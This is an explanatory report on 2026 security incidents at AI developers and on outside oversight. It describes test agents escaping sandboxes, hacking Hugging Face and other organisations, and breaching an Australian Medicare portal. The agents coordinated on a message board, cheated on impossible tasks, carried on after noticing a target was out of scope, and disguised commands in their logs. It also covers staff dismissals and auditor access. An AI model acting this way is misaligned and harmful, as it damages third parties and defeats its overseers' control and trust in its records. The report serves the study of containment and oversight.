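Some of OpenAI's former employees told Reuters that the recorder hadn't surprised them. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had been raising security concerns with top executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some became convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology relatively easily.

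The best-known warning was a 2023 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI. He called it "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", meaning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after the intrusion into OpenAI's messages.

Elana Widmann, a spokesperson for OpenAI, answered that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said the company's recent actions "show that program doing its job". OpenAI also pointed to its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, and said it had restricted access to sensitive work.

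Reuters' sources are anonymous, and a company of OpenAI's size will always have some employees who think it neglects security. After a breach, reporters look for the people who predicted it. But the complaints were specific, and OpenAI's replies mostly concern what it does now. For example, it says it "now" regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which doesn't contradict the three people who said it previously didn't.

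According to РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, an Anthropic developer who resigned publicly in September 2026 similarly said that the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack. A month later, Cathedral was reading Slack messages at Anthropic.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that was supposed to make OpenAI's models safer.

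The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Each task requires an agent to attack a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyber-attacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, isolated from the internet and from the other agents.

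That isolation had been failing for two months. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

1. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed.
2. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
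3. On 4 July the agents' activity made the service crash. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about.
4. Testing resumed on 7 July. The people in charge of the response had not grasped that agents were communicating, or why it mattered.
5. On 8 July agents found another way out.

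Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one. They obtained some internal data, four private code repositories and credentials for the company's live systems. Agents also targeted OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

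Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI prompted an investigation, and a day later the company realised that the attacker was probably its own test. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others.

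Much of this began with broken tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that some of those 198 may have no solution. They were 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat instead of giving up.

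OpenAI describes the attack as a search for answers. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the flags, but expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They broke into another company to get around that check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

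Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but carried on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts more weight on the signals OpenAI missed. The two accounts are compatible, since either a better-behaved model or a better-run sandbox would have prevented the breach.

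METR's 91-page report is the best outside evidence on any of these cases, but its scope was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at the days around the attack. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope, so the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

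Even the agents' own records are not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing by making one command look like another. The disguises METR found were all small in scale, but they show why developers need to protect a log from the model whose actions it records.

### Anthropic looks through its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in 141,006 test runs where Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a model got into the systems of real organisations, with three organisations affected in total. The earliest cases dated from April.

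These were also hacking exercises with a hidden flag. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

The three incidents went differently:

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
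|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 computers that ran a malicious program it had published; it used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to go further | Suspected it, then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation |
| An internal research model | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

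The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic says the affected test machines had no access to its sensitive systems or customers' data.

Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models followed their instructions but were mistaken about their environment. That description fits most of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising a real system, though in two of them it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fall short of ideal behaviour. The newest model behaved best, but as Anthropic acknowledges, three incidents in three different settings are too few to show a trend.

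Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed them. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six.

### Why containment depends on ordinary security work

Developers test models before release to find out what they can do, and they turn off safeguards that would hide those abilities. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. These protections were off during the tests, so only the sandbox was left to contain the models.

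A sandbox consists of software, accounts and network settings that somebody has to maintain. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes and other internal tools. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested whether a change had created a security hole. Reuters' sources worried that outsiders could exploit such holes, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that the models inside the sandboxes could exploit them too.

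A review might not have found every flaw the agents used, because even the software's maker didn't know about several of them. But reviewers could have asked why so many separate tests shared one set of credentials, or why a service the agents could reach was connected to the internet. These are standard questions about least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs) and segmentation (keeping systems apart so that a breach in one doesn't spread). OpenAI wrote in its own report that such fundamentals are as vital as ever. At Anthropic, nobody had taken the simpler step of checking that the test machines were offline.

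The number of agents makes small gaps much more dangerous. Suppose that 20,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of getting through a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

A second barrier of the same strength reduces the risk far more when agents work alone than when they share what they learn. An agent working alone gets through both barriers with a probability of $10^{-8}$, so the chance that any of the 20,000 succeeds is about one in 5,000. If the agents share what they learn, the first to pass one barrier tells the rest how, and all of them can start on the next. The chance of a breakout is then about $0.86 \times 0.86$, or roughly 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, but they explain why the message board mattered so much, and why METR found that the agents reached milestones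 together that none could have reached alone.

Developers can keep monitoring a test even with filters turned off. A program that stops the test when it detects unexpected internet traffic doesn't make the model less capable at its assigned task, so the measurement stays valid. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have caught its incidents earlier. OpenAI's monitoring worked, at least on 27 June, but the person who receives an alarm also needs the authority, and a reason, to stop the experiment.

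Security work can make it rarer for a model to escape its sandbox, limit what an escaped model can reach, and shorten the time before someone notices, which was nine days for the attack on Hugging Face. It can't guarantee containment of a model that finds previously unknown flaws. It also can't make a model inclined to stay inside its sandbox, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's training methods are still the only way to do that.

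### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs and blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew involved the family of research models behind most of the attack, and locked away the weights. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and any models derived from it. It also delayed reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for its frontier models while it tightened its sandboxes and cut back their internet access.

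Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive responsible for product development, took charge of securing the company's internal systems. In August he reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. After Reuters asked for comment on its story in November, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint", a short period of concentrated work on its defences.

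Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check the companies that supply its test environments more closely, and it began talks with METR about an outside review. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that the company also temporarily halted training and reorganised some of its work.

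These measures were expensive, but developers took nearly all of them after a breach. Engineers who repair infrastructure are not building products, and a frozen model brings in no revenue. Outsiders can count the engineers and the days of delay, but those counts don't show whether the new sandboxes would work.

### Does competition reward speed over security?

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is too tense. He thought speed mattered more to them than safety from even America's greatest adversaries.

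Several details fit his claim, because in each case the more secure choice would have slowed somebody down. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. Protections that would have stopped the May malware were still being rolled out to some employees' devices. According to Reuters' sources, internal tools that employees often modified did not get regular security reviews.

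None of this proves that competition was the cause. Companies without competitors also install updates late and ignore alarms, and nobody has compared AI developers with similar firms under less pressure. Phased rollouts are normal practice because a faulty security update can stop a whole company from working. The pauses are evidence against the strongest form of DePue's claim, since OpenAI and Anthropic both put security ahead of speed in the summer of 2026.

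A weaker version of this argument is more convincing. A developer bears the full loss from a delay but only part of the harm from a breach, because some of that harm falls on firms like Hugging Face or on the public. This gives it a reason to spend less on security than would be best for society. Competition strengthens that incentive by increasing the loss from a delay, but it also gives developers a strong reason to guard whatever their rivals would most like to steal. If this is right, we would expect developers to protect their weights better than their test environments. The known cases fit that pattern, though there are few of them.

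A public listing could weaken or strengthen an AI developer's incentive to improve security. Reuters notes that extra layers of security might complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares. But investors may pay less for a company whose secrets a startup can read in an afternoon, and they can demand answers that employees apparently struggled to get.

### What the public record leaves out

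How a developer learned of a breach is often more revealing than what the intruder reached.

| Case | How the developer found out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on two OpenAI devices | OpenAI identified the activity | Not stated |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | The researchers reported it | Not stated; a fix came within 14 hours of the report |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Monitoring noticed part of it, then Cathedral reported it | Anthropic cut off access the same day |
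| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | An alert about other activity by its agents | Nine days from the start of the attack |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | A search of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest |

Hacktron and Cathedral wanted their targets to know about the break-ins. Researchers gain money and reputation by announcing a break-in, whereas a spy loses access once someone notices. The known cases therefore overrepresent friendly intruders and underrepresent skilled hostile ones. Widmann's claim that OpenAI's security programme was "doing its job" fits the discovery of the recorder better than it fits the Hacktron case, in which OpenAI was lucky that the intruders reported what they had done.

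OpenAI and Anthropic also appear in the record most often, partly because they publish investigations and pay people to attack their systems, so a developer that did neither would look safer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst.

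Some of the bias in the public record makes developers' defences look worse than they are, because attackers rarely publish the attempts that good defences stopped. The public knows that Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success only because it later found another way in.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, and no such theft from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic appears to be public. The leaks that RAND had counted by early 2024 show that weights can get out. How reassuring the absence of confirmed thefts is depends on how often a successful theft would become public. Several years without a confirmed case would be good evidence that the weights are fairly safe if half of successful thefts became public, but almost no evidence if only one in fifty did. The lower rate is possible for state spies who copy a file and leave the original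 in place.

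## Can security measures weaken outside oversight?

In outside oversight, people a developer doesn't control, such as auditors, independent evaluators and regulators, examine the developer and its models. They need to see enough to be able to contradict the company, but its security team tries to keep outsiders from seeing much of that material. Rules meant to keep out spies can therefore also keep out critics, whether or not anyone intends it.

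Security conflicts with outside oversight when it requires confidentiality, because each extra person who reads a secret could leak it. Protecting the integrity of logs helps assessors, who need records that neither the company nor a misbehaving agent has edited. For this reason, METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical infrastructure.

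### What assessors need to see

How much secret material an assessor needs depends on the question.

| Question | What the assessor needs | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Its answers, ideally with the filters off | Usually little, but some answers could be hazardous |
| Why did it misbehave? | The written reasoning that developers hide from customers | Material that a rival could use to train a copy |
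| How often does it misbehave inside the company? | Incident logs and full transcripts | Unrepaired weaknesses, other people's data, embarrassment |
| Will monitoring still work on the next model? | Its architecture and training methods | The design itself |
| What has management left out? | Private conversations with staff | Anything those staff know |

METR (2026) sorts the data it holds into four classes by sensitivity. Hidden reasoning and the outputs of private models belong to the third class, while architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents belong to the fourth and most sensitive. But an architecture stays valuable until rivals have something as good, whereas the record of an incident is of little use to an attacker once engineers have repaired the flaw behind it, though it is still useful to a regulator.

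A model's architecture also matters for safety. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misconduct. A new design might let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. An assessor who saw only the shorter written reasoning couldn't tell whether the model was thinking less or writing down less of its thinking. There is also a safety argument for keeping such a design secret. If it made models more capable, a leak would tempt rivals to copy it.

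Assessors need much more access after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its team had six days to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, even though the team considered their judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

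Pre-release assessments of models have similar limits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define that term.

### The dismissals of October 2026

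On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation into a suspected leak. The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three wanted to keep models' reasoning readable. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs, and Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Meanwhile, Greenblatt was working as a contractor on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation.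 The two exchanged messages on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

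OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules. In its first statement, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the company accused them of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust, beyond what the researchers had described in public. The leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, said critical debate happens daily at the company, and promised to keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries their full statement. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the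 firings.

The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled, and all three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company had cited the way he communicated with METR but gave no details, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The reason given to Wang was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access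 itself.

Outsiders can't settle this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted early on that the first reports didn't identify the information or the group that received it. OpenAI has since said it prefers to keep employment matters private. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak calls self-deleting messages basic good practice because they protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but neither side can now use the deleted messages as evidence, even if they might have cleared the people who sent them.

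There is some evidence on motive, but it is mixed. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. A day later Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated this criticism, at least for a while. But it dismissed both men within three weeks, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have dismissed a quieter employee for the same conduct.

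The effect on oversight doesn't depend on who is right. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but not what they did wrong, will probably avoid such contact. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* summarises a letter in which the three told OpenAI's oversight bodies they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled its culture of open disagreement. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a grievance, but it would be surprising if nobody at OpenAI felt that way. The company also had good reason to worry about insiders. Less than two weeks after the dismissals, the Justice Department announced the arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room.

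OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal reports his claim that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, and that it was unclear what either was supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner had also written the 2023 memo that warned of Chinese infiltration, so it is hard to portray him as careless about secrecy. These two disputes don't prove that OpenAI uses security rules to punish critics, but in both, the public couldn't see the document or message at issue and had to rely on someone else's account of it.

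### How far Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors in

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have office space, company computers and access to tools broadly comparable to those Anthropic's own risk assessors use. A week later, METR and Redwood Research described their summer pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

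| Arrangement | What assessors could see | What they could publish | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Most of what an internal risk assessor sees, but staff should not share some categories, including model architectures | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | METR, except that Anthropic can ask for narrow categories to come out; METR may comment on what is missing |
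| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and on devices that stayed in the building | A broad summary of a 61-page report | OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, including questions it couldn't assess | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain their effect |

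Anthropic's terms are the most open of these, but they still exclude the architecture, which an assessor would need to judge whether a future model's reasoning will stay readable. Anthropic says such information has a high risk of leaking. METR could partly make up for this by testing how well monitors catch misconduct by the finished model, but it would learn of a problem only after the company had built the model.

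UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR can publicly describe the nature of any removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. This right reveals little secret information and helps readers a great deal. Suppose assessors carry out 100 reviews and find a serious flaw in 20, and developers remove any mention of the flaw from 15 of the published summaries. Readers then see 95 reassuring summaries, of which about one in six is misleading. If the assessors may say that something important is missing, readers can identify those 15, while an attacker learns that a flaw exists but not where it is.

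METR made a statement of this kind about its Hugging Face report. It could not make one in the OpenAI pilot, although The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo restores the right to make such a statement, so the company has moved closer to its critics' position on this point.

OpenAI has not given outside assessors as much access as it promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that they would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the four assessors can read the company's Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation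 with an employee who approaches it but isn't on the approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

The agreements are also narrow in scope. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but notes that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Assessors with a narrow brief can still find serious faults, as METR and Redwood did in the summer. But when the company chooses the questions, a good report on one of them gives readers little information about the questions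 the company left out.

More access wouldn't help much without more assessors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They would have to read incident reports, training records and test results while designing their own experiments, and would spend most of their time keeping up. Krell is probably right that much will go unread, though METR's people can choose what to read first.

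All this access is also voluntary. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A month later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any outside assessor.

### Three months to tell Australia

Regulators and governments often depend on companies to tell them that an incident has happened. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The portal's blocks didn't stop it, and it retrieved public and non-public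 files.

Little harm followed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The delay drew at least as much criticism. Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November make it possible to divide it up:

1. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, following a review of billions of agent runs.
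2. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. It sent an email to an address where members of the public report security flaws.
3. Staff at the agency saw the email the next afternoon. It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

Coordinated disclosure delays publication, but it is no reason to wait a month before privately telling the owner of a vulnerable system, who has to repair it. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access linked to its systems. Checking so many cases takes time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning before finishing the checks.

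### Ways to reconcile secrecy and oversight

A reporting deadline would have shortened the second of those delays. A 15-day limit like California's, counted from 12 August, would have brought the notice forward to 27 August, and a 72-hour limit like New York's to 15 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the break-in, because both limits start at discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery may even give companies less reason to look for break-ins. A deadline also doesn't ensure that the report reaches somebody who understands it. Australia's nine days suggest that companies also need a named official to call, and that officials need a plan for what to do next.

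Korbak has asked companies for written rules on contact between staff and auditors, which would address the uncertainty left by the October dismissals. Good rules would list the approved channels and forbidden subjects, and specify what happens after an honest mistake. Employees could then check them before speaking, and if the company dismissed someone, others could compare the accusation with the rules.

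But clear written rules can also be restrictive. Apollo's terms forbid it to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing office rumors, which are often wrong, but it also lets management keep an engineer's concerns from the public when Apollo can't verify them itself. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which makes refusing awkward. Such rules also don't make conversations private, and an engineer who has to use a channel the company can read may decide to say nothing.

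Secure rooms, such as those where METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's devices, make material hard to copy. This protects bulky material such as millions of transcripts well, but it does much less to protect an architecture, which an assessor can remember. Reuters has reported that AI companies fear evaluators might take proprietary knowledge to rivals. Escorting assessors also creates a difficulty, since few employees will criticise their managers in front of an escort.

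A company can also share secrets with a few assessors it trusts to keep them. In early 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read the raw reasoning of their best internal models. METR (2026) says it protects such secrets by using six levels of confidentiality, giving each unreleased model an animal codename, and rehearsing awkward questions with new staff.

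Such precautions mean that the outsiders who know most about a developer are among the least free to talk about it. METR, for example, tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping comparisons between companies except in official communications. The public loses little by this if METR's published reports are good, but it has to trust METR's judgement about what to put in them.

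Assessors also become targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from a METR researcher's badly protected server and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits on public AI models. METR didn't notice at first because it was accustomed to heavy usage. In May, while other attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some private models' outputs. It believes that nobody hostile read them, and it has since hired a security lead. Each assessor that a developer shares secrets with is another place they could be stolen from, and most assessors can't afford a large developer's level of security. Keeping the most sensitive material only on the developer's premises reduces this danger, but it leaves the developer in control of the evidence.

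All the arrangements described so far fail if a company's leaders want to hide something from the assessors too. Protected whistleblowing is meant for that case. It lets employees lawfully disclose secrets to someone outside management and forbids the company to retaliate. OpenAI removed one obstacle in May 2024 by dropping clauses that had required staff to keep silent and allowed it to revoke stock options already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

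A regulator that receives a secret may have neither the technical skill to understand it nor the security to protect it. Retaliation is also hard to prove when the employer can point to a broken rule, as OpenAI did in October. A protected channel for exposing wrongdoing would have been little use to Korbak in August. He was talking to METR because OpenAI had asked him to, and he needed a clear answer about what he could say and which app he could use.
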